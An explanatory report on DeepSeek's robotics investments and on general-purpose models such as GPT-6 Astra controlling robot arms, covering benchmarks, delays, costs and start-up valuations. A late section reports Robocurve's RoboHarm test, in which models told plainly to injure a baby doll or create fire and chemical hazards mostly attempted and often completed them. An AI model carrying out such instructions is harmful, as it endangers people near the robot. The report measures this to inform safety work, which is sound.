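DeepSeek and Unitree had announced no joint model, robot or dataset by early December. Four months is a short time for a research project, so this doesn't mean the partnership has failed, but Unitree has moved faster with other partners. On 30 November China's market regulator announced that it had approved a joint venture between Unitree, a CNPC manufacturing company and a Beijing technology company, according to 东方财富网's *宇树联合中石油新设公司获批 但股价一度跌近9%* (2026). Another part of CNPC had bought shares in the placement. The approval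 only allows the partners to set up a company, but it is more concrete than anything DeepSeek and Unitree have made public.

Unitree has also been developing its own AI models for robots. It released the code of UnifoLM-WLA-1.0, which has 6 billion parameters. 中财网's summary of analysts' reports presents the model as part of a plan to develop models, robots and data together, and does not mention DeepSeek. Unitree is not waiting for DeepSeek to supply the robot's software, though it may still want help from a company with more experience of training large models.

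### What DeepSeek gained

DeepSeek gained a closer relationship with Unitree, though it did not need to buy shares to use the company's robots for research, since Unitree already sells them to researchers. The partnership could be more useful if Unitree's engineers helped DeepSeek adapt the low-level software that controls the motors, or let it test new machines early. Neither company has said that this is happening.

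Robot recordings would be more valuable, but the reported terms of the memorandum do not include access to Unitree's data. If Unitree did share recordings, their usefulness would depend on what the robots had been doing. Recordings of a humanoid walking or dancing would teach a model little about folding laundry. A model trained on Unitree's recordings might also work best on Unitree's machines.

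The purchase did not give DeepSeek a team that trains robot models. Unitree's researchers still work for Unitree, and in mid-October DeepSeek had not decided whether to hire its own. Investing in Winverse could be a more direct way to get such a team, if Winverse is developing robot models.

In Unitree's listing, DeepSeek was one of nine strategic investors and accepted the price that Unitree and its bank had set. As lead investor in Winverse, it would negotiate the price. In the two cases worked out earlier, its percentage stake in Winverse would be roughly 11 or 78 times its percentage stake in Unitree.

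## Autumn 2026: general-purpose models start to control robots

On 3 September 2026, about two weeks after Unitree's shares began trading, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The company promoted it as a model for working on a computer. For example, it could build three-dimensional designs of a house, a circuit board and a car transmission, according to *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026). Fitting the parts of a transmission together requires working with positions and angles, so people wondered whether the model could also direct a robot.

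The following week Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, connected Astra to a robot arm with some paintbrushes and had it copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. By the fifth try the painting was remarkably good. The arm cost about $150, according to 虎嗅网's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026). The article also describes an experiment by Wenli Xiao of Carnegie Mellon University, whose team filmed a person doing a new task and gave the video to Astra. Astra then did the task with a robot arm on the first attempt.

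General-purpose models had directed robots since SayCan in 2022, but they only chose the steps and left the movements to other software. Astra could also work out where the gripper should go. According to 虎嗅网, OpenAI had not trained Astra specifically for robots. People tend to post videos of the attempts that worked, so the tests that followed are better evidence of what Astra can do.

### One cycle of control

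Developers connect Astra to a robot through *tools*, programs that the model runs by writing out a command. Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, describe a simple set of them. With their tools, one cycle goes as follows:

1. A tool sends the model the latest camera images and the robot's state, including the position of each gripper.
2. The model compares these with its instruction and with what has happened so far. It then calls the movement tool and states, for each arm, how many metres the gripper should move along three axes, how it should turn and how far it should open.
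3. Conventional software calculates the joint angles that would put the gripper there and moves the joints in small increments. It rejects a command that the joints can't carry out.
4. The tool returns new images, along with the distance that still separates the gripper from its target.
5. The model judges whether it has finished the task. If not, it plans the next movement.

The calculation in the third step is called *inverse kinematics*. Take an arm with two sections, each 30 cm long, that moves only up, down, forward and back. If the gripper should be *x* cm in front of the shoulder and *y* cm above it, the elbow has to bend by an angle that satisfies:

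cos(elbow angle) = (x² + y² − 30² − 30²) ÷ (2 × 30 × 30)

For a point 30 cm forward and 30 cm up, the right-hand side is 0 and the elbow bends by 90°. If the model moves the target 1 cm further forward, the right-hand side becomes 0.034, the elbow bends by 88° and the shoulder hardly moves. Real arms have more joints and need a longer calculation, but engineers worked out how to do it long ago.

In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, the Joint Research Team (2026) found that Astra did worse when it had to supply the joint angles itself, presumably because "1 cm forward" means the same on every robot, while the matching angles depend on how the arm is built. The conventional software has limits too. In Zhou and colleagues' system, it checks whether the joints can make a movement, but not whether the arm will avoid a collision or the grip will hold.

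### Putting a block in a bowl

Robocurve, a firm that tests AI models on robots, used Astra to control two real robot arms, with a camera above them and one on each wrist. When told to put a red block in a bowl, Astra succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 8 of 20, according to 虎嗅网.

Robocurve also had Astra try to fit a round puzzle piece into its slot, and Astra succeeded in 2 of 20 attempts. It often found the piece, gripped it by the knob and carried it close to the slot, but then couldn't push it in. With only 20 attempts per task, Astra's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 99% with the block and from 3% to 30% with the puzzle, but these ranges are still far apart. The puzzle needs more precision, because an error of a few millimetres can keep the piece out of its slot, while the block can land anywhere in the bowl.

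An experiment by the AI data company Toloka shows why looking again after each movement matters. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) compares three ways of using Astra with a two-armed robot. Each of the two tests had 20 fixed scenes. The easier test used one object and one container, and the harder test used three objects and two containers.

In the first arrangement, Astra wrote a conventional program in advance to locate the objects and plan the arm's path. The robot succeeded in 60% of the easier scenes and 30% of the harder ones. It nearly always failed with oddly shaped objects such as clamps, because such a program has to allow for every case beforehand. In the second, Astra chose from a list of ready-made movements, much as SayCan did, and succeeded in only 25% of the easier scenes. When Astra used the camera images to direct the arm as it moved, it succeeded in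 90% of the harder scenes.

Zhou and colleagues had less success with real robots. Without any demonstrations, Astra picked up and put down objects reliably, but across all the tasks it succeeded only 40% of the time. It sometimes chose unsafe grips or movements that the arm couldn't make, and it failed some tasks every time.

They suspected that Astra could determine where objects should go but not how to get them there, so they designed simulated tasks with easy instructions and difficult movements. An arm might have to turn an object while moving it and line it up exactly. Astra completed 11.1% of the tasks.

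### What the RoboDojo percentages mean

RoboDojo is a widely used test of two-armed robots, with tasks such as folding clothes, packing a box and building a tower. Each model gets a success rate, which counts only attempts that complete the whole task, and a Score from 0 to 100, which also gives credit for partial progress.

Success rate and Score can differ considerably. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026), a team from the Chinese robot maker Galbot tested Astra five times on each of ten RoboDojo tasks. Astra succeeded in 13 of the 50 attempts, or 26%, but its Score was about 38. Zhou and colleagues reported a similar success rate on RoboDojo, 26.92%.

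According to Williams, that was briefly enough for first place, ahead of specialised models such as Physical Intelligence's π0.5. The published results of π0.5 on the Galbot Team's ten tasks give a success rate of about 16%. The comparison somewhat favours Astra, because the team deliberately chose mostly tasks on which π0.5 had done badly.

An average over many tasks can also hide poor performance on one of them. On the Galbot Team's ten tasks, Astra's Scores ranged from 100 for classifying objects to 0 for imitating a sorting sequence. A model that always succeeded at twelve tasks, but only 60% of the time at a thirteenth, would still have an average success rate of 97%.

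The rules of a test can matter as much as the model. The Joint Research Team reported a success rate of 81.9% for the original Astra on RoboDojo, three times the other groups' figure, after making two changes:

- **Demonstrations.** Astra first studied the recordings that RoboDojo supplies for training robot models. It wrote itself a package of notes, reference movements and short programs, and could consult it during the test. The model's weights did not change.
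- **More time.** Astra could take up to ten times as many steps as RoboDojo normally allows.

Most of the gain came from the extra steps. The team says these steps roughly tripled the success rate, which implies a rate of about 27% without them, even with the demonstrations. With the extra steps, about three quarters of the unfinished attempts also succeeded, bringing the total to about 82%. Astra could often detect that a movement had failed and try something else, but the usual step limit had been cutting it off.

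Demonstrations helped more on other tests. On four tasks with a simulated humanoid, they raised Astra's success rate from 70.8% to 90.8% within the normal number of steps. They helped most when the test closely resembled the recordings.

Neither advantage carries over easily to a factory or a home. Somebody has to make the demonstrations, and a real robot that keeps trying can wear out its gears, break the object or keep people waiting. When the Joint Research Team moved from simulation to eight kinds of real robot, it could no longer raise the success rate by making more attempts. Astra did well at picking things up from a table but struggled with soft objects, precise contact and long tasks.

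### A simulated humanoid

The testing firm Artificial Analysis began testing general-purpose models on physical robot arms in its own laboratory in October. Its *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes the November tests, which used a simulation of Unitree's G1 humanoid. The G1 has 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The models could write and run programs to control the simulated robot.

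Each model practised every task five times and could keep any notes and programs it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released on 17 November, came first with 71.0 points out of 100, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 57.5 and another OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Sol, with 53.7.

These points include partial credit. GPT-6.2 Astra fully succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, so it must have averaged about 26 points on the other 39 ((7,100 − 6,100) ÷ 39).

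The results varied greatly between tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. Every model could walk the robot to a goal. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models together got only five dishes into the rack. None got any laundry into the washing machine. The models were better at some tasks that resemble factory work than at common household chores.

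### The delay

Astra has to pause for seconds at a time to work out its next movement, according to Williams. If a robot's control loop runs 50 times a second and the model takes three seconds to answer, the loop goes through 150 cycles before it receives a new target. In the meantime the arm can finish its last movement or hold still, but the model can't react to anything. A cup that rolls off an 80 cm table hits the floor in 0.4 seconds, or 20 cycles.

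Walking is harder still, because a robot has to keep correcting its balance. 虎嗅网 describes a test in which someone had Astra set the joint positions of a simulated four-legged robot 50 times per simulated second. The simulation had to pause for each answer, and 250 answers produced about five seconds of walking.

The Galbot Team also paused its simulation while Astra planned the movements of a humanoid. A 30-second run took 250 answers averaging 39.86 seconds each, almost two hours and 50 minutes in total. The robot stayed on its feet in that run, the last of five, but was still 6.5 metres from its goal at the end. A system designed for walking covered the same course in 13 seconds.

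A robot's surroundings can change while the model controlling it is processing. To measure the effect of this delay, the Joint Research Team built a trial version of a test in which the simulated world keeps moving during processing. By the time Astra began to move, its view of the scene was sometimes out of date. It also failed to keep track of side effects, such as a refrigerator door it had left open.

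Developers can partly get round the delay by having the model plan longer movements, like the chunks that VLAs produce. With one-second chunks, a model that takes three seconds would have to become three times as fast to keep an arm moving without pauses, and 150 times as fast to respond to a slip within a single cycle. A model can also write a program that runs at the robot's pace, though such a program can cope badly with surprises, as Toropov's first arrangement shows.

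### The cost of a finished task

Failed attempts also cost money, so the useful figure is the cost per success, which is the cost per attempt divided by the success rate. *GPT-6 Astra Robots* (Blanco, 2026) gives the cost per run of the Robocurve test as $0.94 for Astra and $2.12 for Fable 5.1. Toropov puts Astra's cost at about $5 per attempt.

The Galbot Team reports that Astra used 1.132 billion tokens in 50 attempts at RoboDojo, and 624.8 million in another 50 in which it worked with π0.5. At the Joint Research Team's rule of thumb of about $1 per million tokens, the two sets of attempts would cost about $1,100 and $600. The rate is low because about 98% of the tokens were input that the model had already processed, for which developers charge less.

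| Test | Model | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robocurve, block in bowl | GPT-6 Astra | $0.94 | 95% | $0.99 |
| Robocurve, block in bowl | Claude Fable 5.1 | $2.12 | 40% | $5.30 |
| Toloka, harder scenes | GPT-6 Astra | About $5 | 90% | About $5.60 |
| RoboDojo, ten tasks | GPT-6 Astra with π0.5 | About $12.50 | 48% | About $26 |
| RoboDojo, ten tasks | GPT-6 Astra alone | About $23 | 26% | About $87 |

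The first two rows assume that Blanco's figures apply to the block task. The last two are rough because the Galbot Team may have paid a different rate.

A later estimate for harder tasks is higher. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (23 November 2026) reports that the leading general-purpose model fully completes one in ten of the hardest tasks on RoboDojo-RC, which uses real robots. Counting failed attempts, each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in tokens, or roughly three minutes and $11.50 per attempt.

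That is why Playground, a company that ranks robot models, expects the cost to fall quickly. If progress continued for a year at the pace since September, the leading model would complete about nine in ten of these tasks. Each success would take about three minutes and cost about $12, even if attempts became no faster or cheaper. At the slower pace of the past two years, the model would complete about a quarter of the tasks, at roughly $46 per success.

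The faster projection rests on very little data and depends heavily on two models. Playground's index works like a chess rating, and a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one that a model will outscore its rival on the same test. The leading model's odds of beating π0 doubled every five months for two years, then every five weeks from September. The November releases of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra added 281 points in eight days, which raised the odds fivefold and made up more than half of the three-month gain in points.

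### Ahead of the specialists

General-purpose models now hold the top two places in Playground's index, ahead of every dedicated robot model. GPT-6.2 Astra's odds of outscoring π0, a model from October 2024, are about 100 to 1, but these odds don't measure how much better it is at moving a robot. Playground also finds that the leading models are slow and expensive, which the ranking by test scores doesn't show.

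These models may also have become less general. Models that are good at programming are usually good at controlling robots, and Playground used that pattern to predict how well 21 models would control robots. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 382 points above the prediction and Fable 5.2 scored 190 points above it, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored close to the prediction.

Playground believes that some developers have begun to train their models specifically for robots, though it says its data can't establish the cause. If it is right, the ranking would show that companies with very large models can overtake the specialists by adding robot training, not that general training is enough to control a robot.

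### One large model, or a small one on the robot as well

Researchers disagree about how much further this will go. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that a single large model could well handle both reasoning and movement. 虎嗅网 quotes Zeeshan Zia, a scientist at Amazon, as saying that the "OpenAI of robotics" looked likely to be OpenAI itself rather than a specialist such as Physical Intelligence or Skild.

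Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, expects robots to keep needing small models of their own. Shen argues that Astra is too slow to respond to sudden changes. It is also much too large to run on a robot, so it would lose control of the robot if the internet connection failed.

The best evidence on the division of labour comes from the Galbot Team, which tested Astra alone, π0.5 alone and the two together. In the RoboDojo version of the combined system, π0.5 proposed a sequence of 50 small movements. Astra then either approved the first few or replaced them with a correction of its own. The pair completed 24 of 50 attempts, against 13 for Astra alone, although 86% of the movements came straight from π0.5. On a set of kitchen tasks, the results depended on what π0.5 had seen in training:

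| Kitchen tasks | π0.5 alone | Astra alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tasks from π0.5's training | 13 of 25 | 7 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Combinations from π0.5's training | 3 of 25 | 4 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
| New combinations | 1 of 25 | 14 of 25 | 9 of 25 |
| All tasks | 17 of 75 | 25 of 75 | 29 of 75 |

On familiar tasks, π0.5 gave Astra useful movements to start from. On new combinations, Astra did better alone, perhaps because π0.5's suggestions were poor and Astra wasted effort correcting them. The pair's overall lead over Astra alone is small enough to be due to chance. The pattern was the same in RoboLab, a simpler test. Astra completed 49 of 50 attempts alone and 46 with help from π0.5, while π0.5 alone completed 18.

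These results favour Zhang's side for new tasks that don't need fast or delicate movement. Shen's objection is strongest for tasks that require constant touch. When the Galbot Team had a robot hand turn a cylinder between its fingers, a small network trained for that one task kept the cylinder close to the right angle 77% of the time, compared with 0.5% for Astra. Astra could usually hold the cylinder, but it didn't lift and reposition the fingers quickly enough to keep turning it.

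The two sides disagree partly because Zhang's claim is about what a large model could do one day, while Shen's objections describe GPT-6.2 Astra as it was in September. Astra's progress in the following weeks weakens the arguments based on low success rates, but does less to address those about size and lost connections. A robot that relies on a data centre needs some way to stop safely when the data centre doesn't respond.

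That local software need not be a VLA, however. The Joint Research Team had Astra direct a humanoid while a fast controller handled its walking and balance. If arrangements like this become reliable enough, small models will remain on robots but do a narrower job than today's VLAs. This possibility matters to any start-up that plans to sell robot models.

### Whether the models refuse harmful instructions

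A robot that can follow unfamiliar instructions can also follow harmful ones. Robocurve tested this with RoboHarm, which it published on 18 September, according to Popular AI's *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (2026). Robocurve gave three models five harmful instructions and control of two real robot arms. One instruction was to injure a doll that stood in for a baby, and the others would have created fire, electrical or chemical hazards. Leong (2026) notes in *GPT-6 Astra Stabbed A Doll 17 Times* that Robocurve used plain requests and did not try to trick the models.

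Each model received each instruction 20 times, which makes 100 trials per model. The third model was MolmoAct2, an open VLA from the research institute Ai2. The results come from 凤凰网's *GPT-6 伤人实测曝光* (2026):

| Model | Refused | Attempted | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2% | 97% | 62% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20% | 80% | 34% |
| MolmoAct2 | 0% | Not given | 6% |

The 97% figure applies only to Astra, though the headline of Downing's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* (2026) applies it to AI-controlled arms in general. One sentence in 凤凰网's article also describes the 62% figure as a share of Astra's attempts, which would mean 60 completed trials instead of 62.

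A model can have a low completion rate on harmful tasks because it refuses them or because it lacks the skill to do them. MolmoAct2 never refused, so its 6% rate, the lowest of the three, reflects a lack of skill. A buyer who looked only at completion rates would wrongly conclude that it was the safest.

Fable 5.1 scored 34% partly because it refused 20 of the 100 trials, but mostly because it controlled the arms less well than Astra. It completed 34 of the 80 trials it attempted, or about 43%, compared with 64% for Astra. If it had attempted all 100 and completed the same proportion, its total would have been about 43, so refusals account for only about 9 of the 28 trials that separate it from Astra.

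Popular AI reports that 20 of the test's 22 refusals came from one model refusing one task. That model must be Fable 5.1, which therefore attempted the other four harmful tasks every time.

Popular AI concludes that the machine itself needs limits that do not depend on the model's judgement. The figures support this, because a model that refuses equally often is more dangerous when it controls the robot better. If Fable 5.1 had refused as often as it did but handled the arms as well as Astra, it would have completed about 51 harmful tasks instead of 34.

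## October 2026: why DeepSeek would invest, and whether the price is high

DeepSeek has not explained why it would invest in Winverse. The explanations come mainly from two 虎嗅网 columns and unnamed people who spoke to 凤凰网科技. They are compatible, but some fit the evidence much better than others.

### Four explanations

虎嗅网's column on the DeepSeek connection proposes that Unitree supply the robots, Winverse the models that control them, and DeepSeek the computing power and a general-purpose model to build on. The columnist argues that DeepSeek is good at algorithms and efficient training but has never worked with robot hardware or collected data in the real world.

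Each part of this arrangement is doubtful, because Winverse may not be making robot models, Unitree already develops its own, and DeepSeek is short of computing power. 凤凰网科技 also divides the work differently, with AI developers supplying the "brain" and robot makers the "body". DeepSeek would then provide the brain itself, leaving no obvious place for Winverse. Nobody has reported an agreement between the three companies. A Winverse model running on a Unitree robot, or a contract for DeepSeek's computing power, would make the explanation more convincing.

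The columnist adds that Winverse and DeepSeek would complement each other even if Winverse works on making models faster. But DeepSeek is already known for running models cheaply, so that work would add to a strength it already has.

A second explanation is pressure from OpenAI. According to 凤凰网科技, Liang Wenfeng saw a gap between DeepSeek's models and GPT-6, which led DeepSeek to ask whether larger language models alone would be enough to compete for artificial general intelligence. Both 凤凰网科技 and 虎嗅网 cite GPT-6 Astra's 95% success rate, but that figure comes from a single easy task, putting a block in a bowl.

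GPT-6 can't have started DeepSeek's interest in robots, because DeepSeek paid for its Unitree shares a month before OpenAI released Astra. It may have made that interest more urgent. But if Astra shows that a general-purpose model can control a robot, DeepSeek's natural response would be to improve its own general-purpose model, starting with how it handles images. Pressure from GPT-6 is therefore a better explanation for why Liang would think about robots in the autumn than for why DeepSeek would buy a share of Winverse.

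A third explanation, from 虎嗅网's column on Liang's spending, is that a small stake gives DeepSeek early knowledge of the field and contacts in it. DeepSeek would be among Winverse's first backers if the start-up does well, and would lose little if it fails. The column puts the cost at less than a thousandth of DeepSeek's new funding. That estimate is too low for most of the reported range, since $30 million would be about a five-hundredth of the second round, but even that is a small share.

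This explanation fits the known facts best. One of 凤凰网科技's sources says Liang has little experience of robotics and is studying it intensively, and several say Liang has been meeting founders of robot companies. But Liang could learn a good deal without investing, both from those meetings and from the models that Physical Intelligence and Tencent have published. A shareholder can learn more only if the company agrees to share its results, and nobody has reported such a term. DeepSeek could have learned just as much by joining the round with a small sum, so its decision to lead suggests that it wants more than to learn about robotics.

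The last explanation is that DeepSeek already knew Hu Han's work through former co-authors. That could help explain why it chose Hu over other founders, but not why it wanted to invest in robotics.

DeepSeek's interest is not unusual for a Chinese AI developer. An industry source told 凤凰网科技 that Zhipu and Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, have also prepared for work on robots. A Zhipu fund has invested in dozens of companies, according to 虎嗅网. The planned deal stands out because DeepSeek would lead a seed round at such a high valuation.

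### Building a team or investing in one

凤凰网科技 reported in October that Liang was weighing whether to build a robotics team or invest in other companies. DeepSeek could also do both. By 1 December it was advertising robotics jobs on its website, according to 第一财经's *AI进化速递丨Deepseek官网正式放出具身智能方向人才岗位* (2026).

虎嗅网's column on Liang's spending says that a failed investment would cost far less than a failed team. That depends on the size of the team. Suppose DeepSeek hired 30 people at $500,000 a year each, including their share of office and equipment costs. Over two years, the team would cost $30 million, excluding computing, which is within the range of what DeepSeek might pay for its Winverse stake. Research robot arms would add little to that. A failed team would also leave DeepSeek with code, recordings and trained staff, whereas shares in a failed start-up are usually worth nothing.

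An in-house robotics team would compete for researchers and chips with DeepSeek's main models, which come first in Liang's roadmap. Investing in Winverse would leave the robotics work to Hu.

**Speed.** Winverse's head start over a new DeepSeek group would be short, because it was only a few months old and had not named a team. Buying into an established company saves years. A new team can also produce a first model quickly. Lute, a Warsaw company founded in January 2026, released one in November, according to *Lute's CEO calls touch 'the missing signal' as it raises $20M* (Dina, 2026). Winverse's advantage is Hu, who might not have wanted another job at a large company.

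Neither investing in Winverse nor building its own team would solve DeepSeek's shortage of robot recordings. Winverse has no known fleet of robots, and DeepSeek has no known robot data. DeepSeek's own team could buy robots from Unitree and pay people to operate them, and Winverse would have to do the same with its investors' money. Both would start well behind Skild AI, an American company whose software runs on hundreds of robots at more than 60 businesses (Popa, 2026, *Skild AI hit $100M in run-rate revenue selling robots a brain*).

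**Control over results.** A team inside DeepSeek would work on whatever Liang chose, and DeepSeek could build its results into the next general-purpose model. Winverse would own its models and could sell them to DeepSeek's competitors. DeepSeek has usually published its models for anyone to use, but a start-up that depends on selling models may not want to do the same. As a minority shareholder, DeepSeek would need a separate contract to use Winverse's technology on special terms.

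Investing is therefore better if DeepSeek mainly wants Hu's judgement and doesn't want to distract its own researchers. Building in-house is better if it expects robot control to become a standard part of its general-purpose models, because the people who train those models would then have to do the work anyway. The job advertisements suggest that DeepSeek had not ruled that out.

### Could general-purpose models overtake Winverse?

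Liang's interest in GPT-6 points to the main risk for a company that makes robot models, which is that customers may have no reason to buy a specialised model if general-purpose ones learn to control robots well. By November, the two leading general-purpose models ranked above every dedicated robot model in Playground's index.

The developers of general-purpose models also have a cost advantage. They spread the cost of training a model over many millions of users, so their revenue from robot control has to cover only the cost of the extra training. Winverse would have to recover all its costs from robotics customers. It would raise less than $100 million, while DeepSeek's second round alone came to about $15.6 billion.

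The usual reply is that robots will still need dedicated models, for four reasons.

The first is speed, since a large model that takes seconds to answer can't catch something that slips. An industry source told 凤凰网科技 that GPT-6 needs 40 minutes to pick up a cup. That must be an extreme case, because Playground's figures for November imply about three minutes per attempt at a much harder task, though that is still too slow for most paid work.

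Touch is another. Cameras show where an object is but not how firmly the robot is holding it or whether it has begun to slip. Lute raised $20 million to collect touch data with a portable device that has soft sensors built in. In Lute's own tests of handling vegetables, its first model succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 22% for Physical Intelligence's π0.5. With soft snacks, the figures were 98% and 70%.

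Lute's results don't show how much touch helped, because its model also differs from π0.5 in its design and training data. A fair test of touch would compare two versions of the same model, one with touch data and one without. Lute's test also left out general-purpose models, so it can't show that they would do worse. The results do show that a company less than a year old can build a model that beats a well-known robot model on tasks the company chose, which is mildly encouraging for Winverse.

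Cost matters most for repetitive work. Astra cost $0.94 per attempt in Robocurve's block test. At that rate, a robot that moved 100 objects an hour would need $94 of computing an hour, which is more than most warehouse workers earn. Running a small model on the robot's own computer would cost little more than the electricity and the hardware.

Finally, a robot with a model on board can continue working if its internet connection fails.

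These are good arguments for small, fast models, but they don't establish that separate companies will make them. Google already develops both Gemini and a family of robot models. *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI is advertising robotics jobs, and that the industry source who mocked GPT-6's speed also said OpenAI was training a separate model for robots. A developer with a strong general-purpose model could use it to generate training examples for a smaller one, which would then compete with Winverse.

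A handful of tasks would help to settle the matter:

- picking mixed objects off a moving conveyor, which tests speed;
- pushing a plug into a socket or packing ripe fruit, which tests touch;
- sorting parcels for a full shift, which tests the cost per success;
- finishing a job after someone has cut the internet connection, which tests on-board operation.

Every model would have to use the same robot and have the same time limit and number of attempts, and the time limit would have to include the model's computing time. If general-purpose models came close to the specialists on the first three, the remaining market for robot models would be small. If they continued to fail at touch and cost several dollars per success, Winverse could still have a market. Tidying an unfamiliar kitchen is a less useful test, because general-purpose models already do comparatively well when a task is new and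 speed doesn't matter.

Winning such tests may not be enough to make money. Physical Intelligence writes that it would take a whole company to apply robots to each of construction, surgery and warehouse automation. *The "GPT moment" for robots is already here* (Tutova, 2026) reports that Skild's co-founder Abhinav Gupta likewise expects robots to spread one installation at a time. That protects specialists who know their customers' factories, even if a general-purpose model controls the arm, but not a company that only licenses models to large technology firms, which is the plan investors attributed to Hu in early October.

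The risk is smaller for DeepSeek than for an ordinary investor. If general-purpose models take over robot control, DeepSeek could lose its money in Winverse, but its main business would gain a new market. If they don't, Winverse could be worth a lot, and DeepSeek would own part of what its models lack. The investment works somewhat like insurance and is small enough to be a reasonable premium. If Winverse turns out to speed up large models instead, the investment wouldn't work as insurance, because both companies would benefit from the same trend.

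### What comparable companies are worth

At about $400 million, Winverse would be worth a small fraction of what the best-known robot AI companies are worth. The table converts yuan to dollars at about 6.75 yuan to the dollar, the rate used for the Winverse valuation.

| Company | Date | Sum raised | Valuation | Product | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winverse | October 2026, not final | Tens of millions of dollars | About $400 million | Nothing shown | None |
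| Physical Intelligence | October 2026, in talks | At least $1 billion | About $20 billion | Robot models, with a test service for developers | None yet |
| Skild AI | January 2026 | $1.4 billion | $14 billion | Robot models in commercial use | About $30 million in 2025 |
| AgiBot | December 2026 | Several billion yuan | Over 60 billion yuan ($8.9 billion) | Humanoid robots and their AI | Over 1.05 billion yuan ($156 million) in 2025 |
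| X Square Robot | June 2026 | — | Over 20 billion yuan ($3 billion) | Robot models | — |
| Psibot | July 2026 | — | $1.48 billion | World models for robots | — |
| Yu Tao's start-up | October 2026, unconfirmed | — | About $200 million | Nothing shown | — |

Physical Intelligence's figures come from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg, and the talks might still fail. Investors valued the company at $11.5 billion earlier in the year. Bloomberg's sources said its new service for outside developers had made investors more interested, although the company has no revenue.

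Skild has the clearest evidence of demand among the companies that mainly sell robot models. By September its *run-rate* revenue, the amount it would earn in a year if sales continued at the same pace, had passed $100 million. Its January valuation was about 470 times its 2025 revenue and 140 times the September run-rate. Skild reports that its newest model succeeds 96% of the time on tasks it saw in training and 66% of the time on others.

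The latest valuation of AgiBot, a Shanghai company that makes humanoid robots, is about 57 times its 2025 revenue, according to 凤凰网科技's *智元完成数十亿元新一轮融资，最新估值超过600亿元* (2026). *消息称：智元完成新一轮数十亿元融资，估值超600亿元* (郑, 2026) reported the same round from a separate source, and AgiBot had not commented at the time.

X Square Robot (自变量) may be the most relevant of the larger Chinese companies because it focuses on the robot's "brain". Its valuation passed 10 billion yuan by April and 20 billion by the end of June, according to 爱范儿's *连融 4 轮，投资方群星闪耀，自变量估值突破 200 亿* (2026). Meituan, Alibaba, ByteDance and Xiaomi had each led one of its earlier funding rounds, so Long-Z would be backing Winverse while its parent, Meituan, already owned part of a likely competitor.

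Psibot works on world models, as Winverse may. Dina (2026) reports in *China's Psibot hits $1.48bn betting on 'world models'* that Psibot's founder thinks robot AI is still two years from its "GPT-2 moment". OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in 2019 and ChatGPT more than three years later. If robot AI followed the same timetable, a product for the general public would arrive in about 2032.

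Most of these companies are poor comparisons for Winverse because they have published models, sold robots or at least operated for several years. Yu Tao's start-up is a closer comparison. Yu worked at Tencent's AI Lab and then led work on models for humanoids at the robot maker LimX Dynamics. According to henry, the start-up's first two rounds reportedly valued it at about $70 million and $200 million, and DeepSeek was rumoured to be among the investors. Neither valuation is confirmed. Winverse's first round would value it at almost six times the first figure and twice the second.

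Lute, another young company, has raised $20 million so far. Its valuation is not public, but if investors received 20% of the company for that money, it would be worth $100 million. Lute also has a model, and its robots already work for a large distributor of car parts. Chinese and European start-ups attract different investors, so the comparison is rough.

虎嗅网's column on Liang's spending concludes that $400 million is not outrageous given how much money was flowing into the field. Chinese robot AI companies announced 322 funding deals in the first half of 2026. The 202 deals with published amounts raised more than 93.4 billion yuan, an average of about 460 million yuan ($68 million) each. Worldwide, robotics and physical AI companies raised almost $48 billion in the first nine months of the year, more than in all of 2025.

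Those totals are evidence that investors had the money to pay such a price, but not that Winverse is worth it. The average deal size is calculated from deals that include late rounds by companies already selling thousands of robots. Winverse looks expensive compared with companies at its own stage. The premium is for Hu's reputation and perhaps for DeepSeek's name, since a well-known lead investor makes it easier to hire and raise more money.

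### Warnings of a bubble

A price in line with the market can still be too high if the whole market is overpriced. In November 2025, well before the Winverse deal, China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, warned of a bubble in humanoid robots. It said that more than 150 companies were making them and that very similar products could flood the market.

Valuations kept rising. By June 2026, eight Chinese companies in the field were worth at least 20 billion yuan each, according to 钛媒体's *具身智能“200亿俱乐部”*, which adds that they reached these valuations before their robots had really learned to work. In November, the headline of Gasgoo's *From "Missing Out" to "Landmines"* (2026) described investors' shift from worrying about missing out to worrying about picking a company that would fail.

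Shares in AI companies elsewhere fell sharply that autumn. The Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy American index, dropped 5.5% on 5 November to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). A leading index of chip makers fell by a quarter over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported.

The fall came after Bloomberg's story, so it can't have influenced the $400 million, but it could have affected the final terms, which were still open in October. Prices of private companies usually change late, because nobody sets a new one until the next funding round.

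AgiBot's round suggests that the leading Chinese companies could still raise money easily. In mid-October it planned to raise 1 billion to 1.5 billion yuan at a valuation of about 50 billion. By 1 December it had raised several billion at more than 60 billion. But investors had earlier talked of valuing it at only HK$40 billion to HK$50 billion, or roughly 35 billion to 43 billion yuan, in its planned Hong Kong listing. The investors in the latest round paid about 40% more than the top of that range, so they will lose money if AgiBot lists within it.

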